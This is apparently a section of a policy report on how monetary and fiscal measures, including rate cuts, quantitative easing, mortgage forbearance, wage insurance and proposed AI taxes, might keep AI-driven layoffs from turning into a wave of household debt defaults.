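A central bank normally cuts its interest rate when spending falls. In the autumn of 2026, however, the three biggest Western central banks raised theirs because expensive energy was pushing up inflation. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September for the first time since 2023, then held it in October by ten votes to two (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). The European Central Bank (ECB) raised its rate in September by a unanimous vote (Continuum Economics, *ECB Hikes by 25bp to 2.5%, leaves the door open*). The Bank of England followed in November by eight votes to one (Popowicz, 2026, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*).

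All three aim for 2% inflation. The European figures below come from two Xinhua reports, *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026) and *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026). Core inflation excludes food and energy.

| | Policy rate | Yearly inflation | Core inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.75% to 4% | 3.7% (September) | 2.6% |
| Euro area | 2.5% | 3.7% (November) | 2.4% |
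| United Kingdom | 4% | 3.6% (October) | 2.8% |

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England could therefore cut by about four points before reaching zero, and the ECB by two and a half. Eggertsson and Egiev note that several central banks tried slightly negative rates after 2008, and the ECB went as low as −0.5%. But the Federal Reserve cut by about five points in each of the slumps that began in 2001 and 2007, so in a slump of that size it would now reach zero about a point short of the cut it needed. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England could just manage the 3.34-point cut needed after automation in Brault and colleagues' model, but the ECB could not.

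Falling prices would leave central banks less room to lower real interest rates, because a policy rate of zero means a real rate of −2% when inflation is 2%, but +2% when prices fall by 2% a year.

Inflation could stop central banks from cutting rates well before rates reach zero. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, expects energy costs to lift British inflation to about 5% by mid-2027, according to Financial News' *Energy bills push Bank of England to 8-1 rate rise* (2026). If AI layoffs arrived then, the Bank would have to choose between helping debtors and restraining prices, which is roughly the dilemma Richard Murphy predicted. The dilemma might not last long, since mass layoffs would slow inflation.

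### Cheaper loans, for people who can get them

A rate cut lowers payments for borrowers with variable-rate loans. It also encourages other people to borrow and spend, which supports the incomes debtors use to repay their loans.

Suppose someone takes out a $240,000 mortgage at a fixed rate for 30 years:

| Mortgage rate | Monthly payment | Yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1,439 | $17,267 |
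| 5% | $1,288 | $15,460 |
| 4% | $1,146 | $13,750 |

Cutting the interest rate by two percentage points saves about $3,500 a year, a fifth of the payment. The household in the earlier examples has an older loan of the same size, pays $20,000 a year, and is $10,000 a year short after a lasting 25% pay cut. Refinancing into a new 30-year loan at 4% would cover $6,250 of that shortfall, though almost half of the saving comes from repaying the debt over more years.

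But a lender has to agree to the new loan. American lenders generally want debt payments below about 45% of a borrower's income before tax, so this loan requires an income of at least $31,000, and more if the borrower has other debts. Someone without a job has little chance of qualifying at any interest rate. Some borrowers with government-insured mortgages can refinance without new proof of income, but most mortgages don't allow this.

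Mortgage rates don't always follow the central bank's rate, because a 30-year rate depends on the short-term rates investors expect over many years. The Federal Reserve cut its rate by one percentage point between September and December 2024, but the average 30-year mortgage rate rose from about 6.1% to almost 6.9%.

Relief works better when it arrives automatically. *Interest Rate Pass-Through* (Di Maggio, Kermani and colleagues, 2017) studied Americans whose adjustable-rate mortgages reset after the 2008 crisis. Their payments fell by up to half, and their car purchases rose by up to 35%. The borrowers used part of the savings to pay down debt rather than spending it.

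### Buying bonds

Once its short-term rate is near zero, a central bank can buy long-term bonds. This raises their price, which lowers the interest that new buyers earn, and other long-term rates tend to follow. Between late 2008 and early 2010 the Federal Reserve bought about $1.7 trillion of bonds, most of them backed by mortgages. Gagnon, Raskin and colleagues (2011) estimated that these purchases lowered ten-year interest rates by 0.3 to 1 percentage point. Joyce, Tong and Woods (2011) estimated that the Bank of England's first £200 billion of purchases raised British output by 1.5% to 2% at the peak, and inflation by 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points.

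Both estimates come from researchers at the central banks that made the purchases. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty Shades of QE*, compared dozens of such studies and found that central bankers report larger effects than academics do. The purchases probably helped, but nobody knows the size of the effect to within a factor of two or three.

The Federal Reserve's bond purchases helped some debtors much more than others. Di Maggio, Kermani and Palmer (2020) found that the first purchases set off a wave of refinancing, mainly among people whose loans were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to back. Owners with larger loans, which many well-paid professionals have, benefited less. Beraja, Fuster and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Heterogeneity and the Refinancing Channel of Monetary Policy*, found that refinancing rose least where house prices had fallen furthest, because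 owners there had too little equity to qualify. Those areas also tended to have the most unemployment. If many people in one city lost their jobs to AI and house prices there fell, bond purchases would probably help that city least.

In Eggertsson and Egiev's model, buying short-term government bonds when interest rates are zero has no effect, however much money the central bank creates, because it only swaps one asset that pays no interest for another. The purchases do have an effect if people expect the extra money to stay in circulation permanently, because they then expect higher prices later and have a reason to spend now. The purchases after 2008 could also lower interest rates on long-term and mortgage bonds, which were still above zero.

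### Lending to institutions that run short of cash

When depositors rush to withdraw their money from a sound bank, the central bank can lend it the cash. Central banks have long followed the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot's rule of lending freely in a panic, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. This keeps lenders from calling in loans or dumping assets, so borrowers who can pay can still borrow, but it doesn't reduce anyone's debt.

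The best evidence that central bank lending to troubled banks works comes from Mississippi, which was split between two Federal Reserve districts during the Great Depression. The Atlanta Fed lent readily to troubled banks in the southern half of the state, while the St. Louis Fed mostly refused to lend to those in the northern half. Richardson and Troost (2009) found that after a panic in late 1930, the southern half had fewer bank failures, a smaller fall in lending and a faster recovery in trade. The two halves had similar economies, so the difference in policy is a plausible explanation.

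In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve offered banks loans of up to a year against government-backed bonds, counting the bonds at face value even though their market value had fallen. This was fairly safe because the bonds would eventually pay in full. A mortgage may not be repaid in full if the borrower has permanently lost most of their income. Lending against such mortgages can give a bank time, but it can't make up the loss, and a central bank that lent against them at face value would be taking on the loss itself.

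Many of the institutions most exposed to AI losses also have no routine access to these loans. Private credit funds and nonbank companies that collect mortgage payments can't normally borrow from the Federal Reserve. The Fed can lend to a fund's bank, but that bank may still demand repayment if the fund's loans to software companies have lost value. Since January 2025, the Bank of England has been able to lend to insurers and pension funds in a crisis, but only against British government bonds.

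### A target for the price level

A central bank with an ordinary inflation target doesn't try to make up for past misses. If prices stay flat for two years instead of rising by 2% a year, they end up about 4% lower than borrowers expected, and the central bank aims for 2% again from there. A debt of $240,000 remains about $9,600 larger in real terms than the borrower had planned for. Under a price-level target, the central bank would aim for faster inflation until prices reached the level borrowers had expected. This is close to what Fisher wanted, and expecting that inflation would also encourage people to spend during the slump.

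Sweden tried a version of this in September 1931. It stopped exchanging its currency for gold a week after Britain did, and the finance minister announced that policy would preserve what the krona could buy at home. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, used a new weekly index of consumer prices as a guide. It first raised its interest rate to 8%, fearing inflation, and then cut it in steps to 2.5% by the end of 1933. Consumer prices stayed almost level, even though the match manufacturer Ivar Kreuger's business empire collapsed in 1932 and threatened one of the country's biggest banks. Berg and Jonung (1999), in *Pioneering Price Level Targeting*, consider the policy a success.

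Sweden's experience supports only half of Fisher's claim. Sweden stopped prices from falling, but it didn't raise them back to where they had been when people borrowed. It was also helped by a fall of roughly 30% in the krona's value against the dollar, which made imports more expensive. Countries can't all devalue against each other at once. Stable prices didn't keep people in work either, and more than a fifth of Swedish trade union members were unemployed in 1932 and 1933.

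The United States attempted the harder task of restoring prices to their earlier level after it left the gold standard in 1933. By 1937, wholesale prices were about a third above their 1932 average but still about 10% below their 1929 level, and some of the rise came from drought and government limits on farm output. Japan did worse. Its central bank adopted a 2% inflation target in 2013 and bought enormous quantities of bonds, yet inflation spent most of the next nine years below the target. A central bank not bound by the gold standard can therefore probably halt a deflation if it acts early, but Fisher's belief that it can always restore prices to their earlier level looks too confident.

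### A target for total money income

Some economists would rather target the country's total money income and let prices vary. Kevin Sheedy (2014) argued in *Debt and Incomplete Financial Markets* that this shares risk better between borrowers and lenders, because people repay fixed debts out of money income. Suppose output normally grows by 2% and prices by 2%, so money income grows by 4%. The two targets give different results when something unusual happens to output:

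| | Growth in output | Money income, if prices must rise 2% | Prices, if money income must rise 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 2% | +4% | +2% |
| AI raises productivity | 5% | +7% | −1% |
| Energy becomes scarce | 0% | +2% | +4% |

In an AI boom, the average debtor does better under the price target because their income grows faster. The income target would allow mild deflation, much as Selgin recommends. In an energy shock like the current one, debtors do better under the income target. Borrowers who owe three times their income at 5% interest would need net payments of 3% of income to keep their debt-to-income ratio steady, compared with 9% under the price target.

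Either target protects debtors only on average. A few households could lose all their pay while the central bank hit its target exactly.

People also have to believe a central bank's promise to let inflation overshoot its target. In 2020 the Federal Reserve said it would let inflation run above 2% for a time after periods of low inflation. Prices then rose much faster than it had intended, and in August 2025 it dropped the policy. A similar promise would be harder to believe next time.

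### Can cheap money answer lost skills?

Citrini Research objects that rate cuts would not bring back the jobs that AI has taken. This is clearly right for the product manager in its example. Even if she could refinance at a rate two percentage points lower, her mortgage would still take about 80% of her new pay.

The mainstream reply is that monetary policy has to keep total spending and prices from falling so that the product manager's loss doesn't spread, but it doesn't have to rescue her. Suppose AI layoffs raise unemployment from 4% to 5%, and restaurants and shops then lose enough customers to push it to 6%. Cutting rates could help the waiters and shop assistants get rehired, because AI has not replaced them. It would also support house prices, so the product manager could sell her home for more and her lender would lose less.

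Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, worries about the other one-point rise. In February 2026 she said that higher unemployment during a productivity boom might not mean the economy had spare capacity, so raising demand might not reduce unemployment without adding to inflation. If displaced professionals can't yet do the jobs that employers need to fill, extra spending mostly raises prices and pay in other occupations. A central bank would have to work out how much of the unemployment came from weak spending and how much from this mismatch. Falling core inflation would suggest that spending was too weak and that rate cuts were safe. Energy prices make core inflation harder to interpret because they feed slowly into other prices.

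Keen and others in the endogenous-money tradition also object that people who already owe too much won't borrow more at any interest rate. The behavior of American households after 2008 partly supports this. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero from December 2008, yet household debt fell from about $12.7 trillion in 2008 to $11.2 trillion in 2013, partly because so many people defaulted. Low rates didn't revive borrowing as quickly as the mainstream account implies. But total spending began growing again in 2009, well before household borrowing did, helped by government deficits as well as low rates. The recovery was slow, and unemployment didn't return to its level at the start of the recession until late 2015.

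Households now spend a much smaller share of income on debt payments than they did in 2007, so more of them could respond to a rate cut. Fewer could respond if many well-paid borrowers lost income at once. Lower rates might also speed up the displacement by making data centers cheaper to build.

### What officials have said about AI and interest rates

Central bankers disagree about AI more than their recent votes suggest. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said the economy was approaching "the most significant reorganization of work in generations" and that job losses might come before new jobs (The Standard, *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise*). Fellow governor Christopher Waller thought that Citrini exaggerated AI's effect on employment (Longport, *Federal Reserve Governor warns*).

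European officials have expected gradual change. At the ECB's October 2025 press conference, its president, Christine Lagarde, said that the "labour impact of AI will take time", according to the summary in FXStreet's *European Central Bank set to keep interest rates unchanged* (2025). In December 2025, Bailey told the BBC that AI was likely to displace workers, as the Industrial Revolution had, and stressed the need for training.

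Before he became chair of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh made the best-known argument that AI justifies lower interest rates. He wrote in a newspaper article that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force" (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, 2026). If companies can produce more with the same workers, the economy can grow quickly without shortages, and the central bank doesn't need high rates to restrain it. Michael Barr replied that greater efficiency might not lower prices soon, according to GlobeSt's *Debate over AI growth pits Fed exec against Trump's pick for chair* (2026).

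Warsh was more cautious at his confirmation hearing. He said the Federal Reserve needed better data on productivity and that AI's effects on jobs were unclear and might lag (MeriTalk, *Federal Reserve Nominee Warsh Says AI Is Reshaping the Economy*). As chair, he has overseen a rate increase. In October he still argued that rising productivity lets the economy grow faster without inflation (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*), but he used the point to explain why he wasn't worried about strong growth.

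The economist Nouriel Roubini argues in *Kevin Warsh Rude Awakening* (Roubini, 2026) that Warsh's original argument leaves out half of the effect. He says faster growth would also raise the natural rate of interest, because companies would want to invest more. The policy rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy is the natural rate plus expected inflation. If AI lowered inflation from 2% to 1% but raised the natural rate from 1% to 2%, that policy rate would stay at 3%. Cook likewise said the AI investment boom could push up the neutral rate in the short term.

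Both sides could be right at different times, since the natural rate in Fornaro and Wolf's model first rises and later falls. The later stage is more dangerous for debtors, because layoffs would come when interest rates were already low.

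## What governments could do

The Covid pandemic is the closest thing to a test of whether a government can stop mass job losses from turning into mass defaults. US unemployment reached almost 15% in the second quarter of 2020, above the 10.2% in the Citrini memo. *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) found that arrears still fell, from 3% to 1.8%. Based on local economic conditions and borrowers' credit records, it predicted that mortgage defaults would peak at 6.8%, but the actual rate averaged less than 2%. That means 1.5 to 2.5 million expected defaults did not happen.

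In March 2020, Congress supported incomes and eased debts at the same time by passing the CARES Act. The act sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. Two more rounds of checks followed, and the three rounds cost roughly $800 billion. The extra $600 a week was equivalent to $31,200 a year, so most people who received it got more in benefits than they had earned at work.

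The act also gave borrowers the right to pause payments temporarily (forbearance) on about two-thirds of mortgages and 90% of student loans, according to NBER's *Lessons from Pandemic-Related Debt Forbearance*. Between March 2020 and May 2021, more than 70 million people obtained forbearance on loans worth $2.3 trillion, but they skipped only $86 billion of payments. More than 90% of eligible mortgage borrowers never asked for forbearance, and about a fifth of borrowers in forbearance had obtained it in case they needed it later and kept paying in full.

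It is hard to say how much of the result came from forbearance and how much from the checks and benefits. The best evidence comes from a size limit in the law, which covered government-backed mortgages but not loans just too large to qualify. Just below the limit, forbearance was 1.6 percentage points more common, and the default rate fell about 0.7 points further below its expected level. This suggests that every two payment pauses prevented about one default. Some of that effect reflects how loans were reported, because the law told lenders to keep reporting a paused loan as current if it had been current before. A family that had stopped paying could therefore still appear current in the data, although it was also temporarily safe from foreclosure.

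About 55% of the relief from forbearance, measured in dollars, went to people with above-median incomes, many of whom earned too much to receive stimulus checks. A similar program would therefore reach many displaced professionals. But those with the largest mortgages would depend on their lenders to offer relief voluntarily, as such borrowers did in 2020.

### Why a pause would help less next time

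Most people who lost their jobs in the spring of 2020 were soon working again, and unemployment was below 7% by the end of the year. About three-quarters of the mortgage borrowers in forbearance had left it by May 2021. Cherry and colleagues expected those who stayed in forbearance until September to owe an average of $14,200 in missed mortgage payments, about 3.4 months of their income. Adding that to the loan and spreading it over 25 years would raise their payments by $90 to $120 a month, which most people with a job could probably manage.

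A payment pause helps less when a pay cut is lasting. Suppose the household in the earlier examples now takes home $60,000 instead of $80,000, and needs $50,000 for essentials and $20,000 for its mortgage. If its lender pauses the mortgage for a year, the household can save $10,000, which covers the next year's shortfall. In the third year it is $10,000 short again and owes at least $20,000 more than if it had kept paying. Lenders in 2020 could reasonably guess that a waiter's job would come back. After AI layoffs, they would have much more trouble telling temporary job losses from permanent ones.

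The pandemic relief may also have raised inflation, which reached 9.1% in June 2022. Broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine caused much of it, but economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that government support had added about 3 percentage points by the end of 2021. The same transfers would probably raise prices less after AI layoffs, because companies that automate keep producing, unlike the restaurants that closed in 2020. That advantage would shrink if the layoffs came during an energy shortage like the current one.

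### What each measure would do for one household

Suppose the pay cut is permanent, so the household is $10,000 short every year. The figures leave out taxes and assume a mortgage rate of 6%.

| Measure | What the household gains | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Nothing once the worker has a new job | Employers and taxpayers |
| Wage insurance at half of the lost pay | $10,000 a year for two years | Taxpayers |
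| Basic income of $12,000 per adult | At least $12,000 a year | Taxpayers |
| One-year pause in payments | $20,000 once, to repay later | The household |
| Stretching the loan to 40 years | About $4,200 a year | The household, in extra interest |
| Stretching it and cutting the rate to 3% | About $9,700 a year | The lender |
| Cutting the debt by $40,000, same payments | Nothing for now; the loan ends about six years early | The lender |

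Unemployment insurance usually pays about half of a worker's old wage for 26 weeks, up to a cap that matters a lot for professionals. California's cap was $450 a week in 2025, so Citrini's product manager would have collected at most $11,700 during a six-month search that cost her $90,000 in pay. But the program already exists, and workers don't have to prove that AI took their jobs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that people may need longer than six months to find work if demand for their occupation has collapsed. People search harder as their benefits run out, so paying for longer reduces how hard they search. This is less of a drawback when jobs are scarce, because searching harder then achieves less.

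Unemployment insurance stops when a worker takes a new job, but wage insurance then covers part of any drop in pay. The United States tried it for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade, paying half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that eligible workers were more likely to find jobs, and that taking lower-paid work sooner did not noticeably reduce their long-run earnings. Congress let the program lapse, and nobody who has lost a job since June 2022 can use it. The program paid at most $10,000 in total and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so the household in the table would have received nothing.

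A new version for AI would need a rule about who qualifies. An employer might cut staff because of AI, weak sales and high interest rates all at once. It also isn't obvious why someone displaced by a chatbot deserves more help than someone displaced by a warehouse robot. Dynan and colleagues suggest looking for signs of structural change, such as mass layoffs or shrinking employment in an occupation, instead of trying to identify the cause of each layoff.

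Unlike the measures in the table, training could raise pay permanently. Its record in the United States is mixed. The programs that work best screen applicants and prepare them for occupations where local employers are hiring. Such programs are harder to arrange if AI keeps changing which occupations are in demand.

Basic income avoids the question of who qualifies by paying everyone, which makes it expensive. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year. It would keep the household in the table solvent, but most of the money would go to people who had not lost any pay.

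### Lower payments prevent more defaults than lower debts

After the 2008 crisis, the US government paid lenders to modify the mortgages of struggling borrowers. Some borrowers got only lower monthly payments, while others got a similar reduction and had part of their debt forgiven. In *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, Ganong and Noel (2020) compared otherwise similar borrowers just on either side of the program's cutoffs. Forgiving debt without lowering payments further had no significant effect on defaults or spending, but lowering payments by extending loans, without forgiving any debt, had large effects. In related work for the JPMorgan Chase Institute, they and two colleagues estimated that cutting payments by 10% reduced defaults by 22%.

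Forgiving mortgage debt was also expensive. Chicago Booth's *How Financial Companies Pushed Expensive Mortgages* puts the public cost at about $10,000 per borrower and $800,000 per foreclosure avoided, which implies that the government paid to reduce about 80 borrowers' debts for each foreclosure it prevented.

This fits Ganong and Noel's finding that lost income triggers most defaults. A family that can't make next month's payment gains little from owing less in 2045. The program also usually left borrowers underwater, because it aimed to reduce the debt only to 115% of the home's value. A cut large enough to let a family sell the house and move to where the jobs are might have done more. The borrowers in the program also had enough income to make a reduced payment, and Citrini's product manager probably wouldn't.

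After 2008, many lenders didn't volunteer to extend loans, even though giving a borrower more time to repay costs the lender little as long as the payments continue. This was partly because the companies that collected the payments often didn't own the loans. Agreeing on standard terms for extensions before any wave of layoffs would help more than a new subsidy once the layoffs had started.

### Public jobs and newly created money

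Governments can also support spending directly by hiring displaced workers. This gives workers a wage that lenders will accept as proof of income, and the public benefits from their work. The Works Progress Administration employed more than 3 million Americans at its peak in 1938, mostly on construction. Designing useful jobs for several million former accountants and programmers would be harder, though schools, care homes and tax offices could probably employ many of these workers.

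A central bank could create the money for transfers instead of the government borrowing it from investors. This came close to happening in 2020 and 2021, when the Treasury borrowed for the relief programs while the Federal Reserve bought more than $3 trillion of government bonds. The new money ends up in banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve, which pays interest on them, so it is cheapest when interest rates are near zero. At current rates, $400 billion of new money would cost about $15 billion a year. With inflation at 3.7%, the Federal Reserve would also probably raise rates to offset the extra spending.

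Keen has long proposed a version aimed at private debt, in which everyone receives the same sum and anyone with debts must use it to repay them. Going by Ganong and Noel's evidence, this would prevent few mortgage defaults unless lenders also lowered monthly payments. It would do more for people with credit card debt, because their minimum payments fall with their balances.

### What replacing the lost pay would cost

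If AI displaced 8 million workers, paying each of them $50,000 a year would cost the government $400 billion a year, or about 1.3% of GDP. (CRFB's *12-Month Deficit Totals $1.7 Trillion, Debt Approaches 100% of GDP* puts the 2025 deficit at $1.78 trillion, or 5.9% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $30 trillion. A year's growth would bring that to between $31 and $32 trillion.) If none of the 8 million found other work, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to almost 9%. It would take more than 10 million displaced workers to reach the memo's 10.2%, and the same payments would then cost about $530 billion a year.

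The government would also lose tax revenue. If each displaced worker had earned $70,000 and the federal government had collected about 25% of that in income and payroll taxes, it would lose $140 billion a year. Some of the lost pay would turn into profits, but the government taxes profits at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of 15% on income from capital. If all the lost pay became profit, the government would recover $84 billion and the total cost would be $456 billion. If it all went to customers as lower prices, the government would recover nothing directly and the cost would be $540 billion, or about 1.7% of GDP.

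A government that wanted only to protect mortgage lenders could spend far less. If half of the 8 million displaced workers had mortgage payments of $20,000 a year, covering them would cost $80 billion a year. But shops and restaurants would still lose most of these workers' spending, and some of their employees would then need help too.

The United States could afford the program's cost of $456 billion a year for a year or two, since the three rounds of pandemic checks cost more. A permanent program would be much harder to pay for. The federal deficit was already $2 trillion in fiscal 2026, and net interest payments rose by 11% (Revell, 2026, *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge*). Interest had passed $1 trillion for the first time the year before (The Fiscal Times, 2025), which is more than twice the program's annual cost. Borrowing to fund the program for ten years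 would add about $4.6 trillion to the debt, before interest.

Most federal revenue also depends on people having jobs. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for February 2026* (2026) shows that individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 85% of receipts from October 2025 through February 2026, while corporate income taxes supplied 5%. Individual income taxes also cover dividends and capital gains, so the share from taxes on work is smaller, about three-quarters as estimated in Ramzanali (2026), *34 Ways to Tax AI*. Corporate tax receipts were 23% lower than a year earlier. A 2025 law lets companies deduct more of what they invest, so the data center boom reduces revenue for now.

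Faster growth would help government finances in the long run. In the most extreme scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, AI raises productivity growth by one percentage point a year and gradually displaces 6% of workers, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. After 30 years, federal debt is about 126% of GDP, which is 49 percentage points below official projections but above today's 101%. If some of the extra income went to well-paid workers instead, it would be taxed at the higher rate that top earners pay. Debt would then be 94 percentage points below projections, and lower as a share of GDP than it is now. These figures exclude any new help for displaced workers and assume that spending keeps up with production, which Dynan and colleagues warn might not happen.

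### Proposals to tax AI

Several members of Congress have proposed paying for help with taxes on AI. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI companies might give the government about 3% of what they earn each time someone uses a model. The main bills of 2026 go further:

| Sponsor | Where the money comes from | What it pays for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders, June | Half the shares of large AI companies, taken once as a tax | Dividends to the public, health care, housing | Introduced; no co-sponsors by late September |
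| Representative Greg Casar, August | A tax on AI use or revenue that rises with unemployment | Public jobs | Introduced with two colleagues |
| Senator Mark Kelly, September | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Training and higher unemployment benefits | Introduced; no co-sponsors at the time |
| Senator Ron Wyden, October | A tax on data centers and an end to some of their tax breaks | Help for displaced workers | Draft bills |

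None of these has become law. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's old wage for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Its fund would begin with $30 billion from the Treasury, enough to pay 600,000 people $50,000 each for a year. Wyden's benefits bill, which three other Democratic senators support, would cover more kinds of workers, including gig workers, and extend benefits during downturns. It would also create "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after losing work to AI, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

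Casar's tax would fall on either a company's revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens it sells, whichever is higher. (A token is a small chunk of text or other data that a model processes.) According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026), the rate would rise with unemployment so that the jobs program could grow when people need it. This would provide more money for jobs during a slump, but the rate would also rise if an oil shock or a banking crisis, rather than AI, had caused the unemployment.

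Sanders estimates that his fund would initially pay each person about $1,000 a year (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Paying about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year. The fund could pay out only 5% of its value annually, so it would need to hold shares worth $6.8 trillion. The fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. The payment would also replace only 2% of a lost $50,000 income.

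There is still a good argument for public ownership of AI companies, because the shares would pay most if AI replaced workers profitably. But they would pay little if a price war kept AI cheap while layoffs continued. The idea has some support outside the left. President Trump has talked about giving "pieces" of AI companies to the public, and OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund.

### Objections to taxing AI

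Most of the proposed taxes would raise little compared with the cost of mass displacement. If AI companies took in $1 trillion a year, Amodei's 3% tax would raise $30 billion. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes another bill, from Representative Andrea Salinas, that would charge data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity and raise $1.76 billion a year by Salinas's estimate. That would cover less than half of 1% of the $400 billion.

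Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that a tax on AI can't both slow its use much and raise a lot of money, because the less people use AI, the less there is to tax. They think a tax on tokens would also raise costs for every business that uses AI, including those that haven't laid anyone off. A tax on windfall profits would avoid that problem, but such profits are hard to identify and may not arrive for years.

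The conflict matters less if firms automate too much, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue, because slowing automation is then a benefit. But the tax they propose would apply to automated jobs, and a tax on tokens is a crude substitute for it. A hospital that uses AI to help its doctors would pay the same rate as a company that uses AI to replace its clerks.

It is also hard to define what to tax. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asked what counts as one robot, or one token, when software can divide and rearrange data endlessly. Layoffs are easier to count, and Ramzanali's list includes a tax on them. American employers already pay somewhat higher unemployment insurance taxes if they lay off more people. But a layoff tax would miss companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, and so far AI seems to have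 reduced hiring of young workers more than it has caused layoffs.

Critics of data-center taxes expect companies to build abroad instead. Leddy reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low and simple taxes, raised this objection to Wyden's plan to remove a tax break for data centers. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute shares this concern but partly agrees with Wyden. He would start by ending the subsidies data centers receive, because he thinks companies would build the centers anyway.

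Gordon and Patel would tax all income from capital more heavily. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, from the Tax Foundation, instead favors taxing consumption and changing unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of training. Taxing capital income seems better for preventing a debt spiral, since wealthy owners would pay much of the tax out of money they'd otherwise have saved. A consumption tax would raise living costs for displaced families who already spend everything they have, unless the government refunded them. But receipts from capital gains fall sharply when share prices do, so the government would still have to borrow during a crash.

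Congress might also act too late. In 2020 it passed the CARES Act within weeks, because the emergency was obvious and nobody could blame the people who had lost their jobs. AI could displace workers over several years without any single month looking like an emergency. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office and one of Dynan's co-authors, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI will do to federal taxes and spending. Benefits that expand automatically when unemployment rises, as in Wyden's draft, would not have to wait for a new law, but they would still miss people like the product manager, who find new work at much lower pay.
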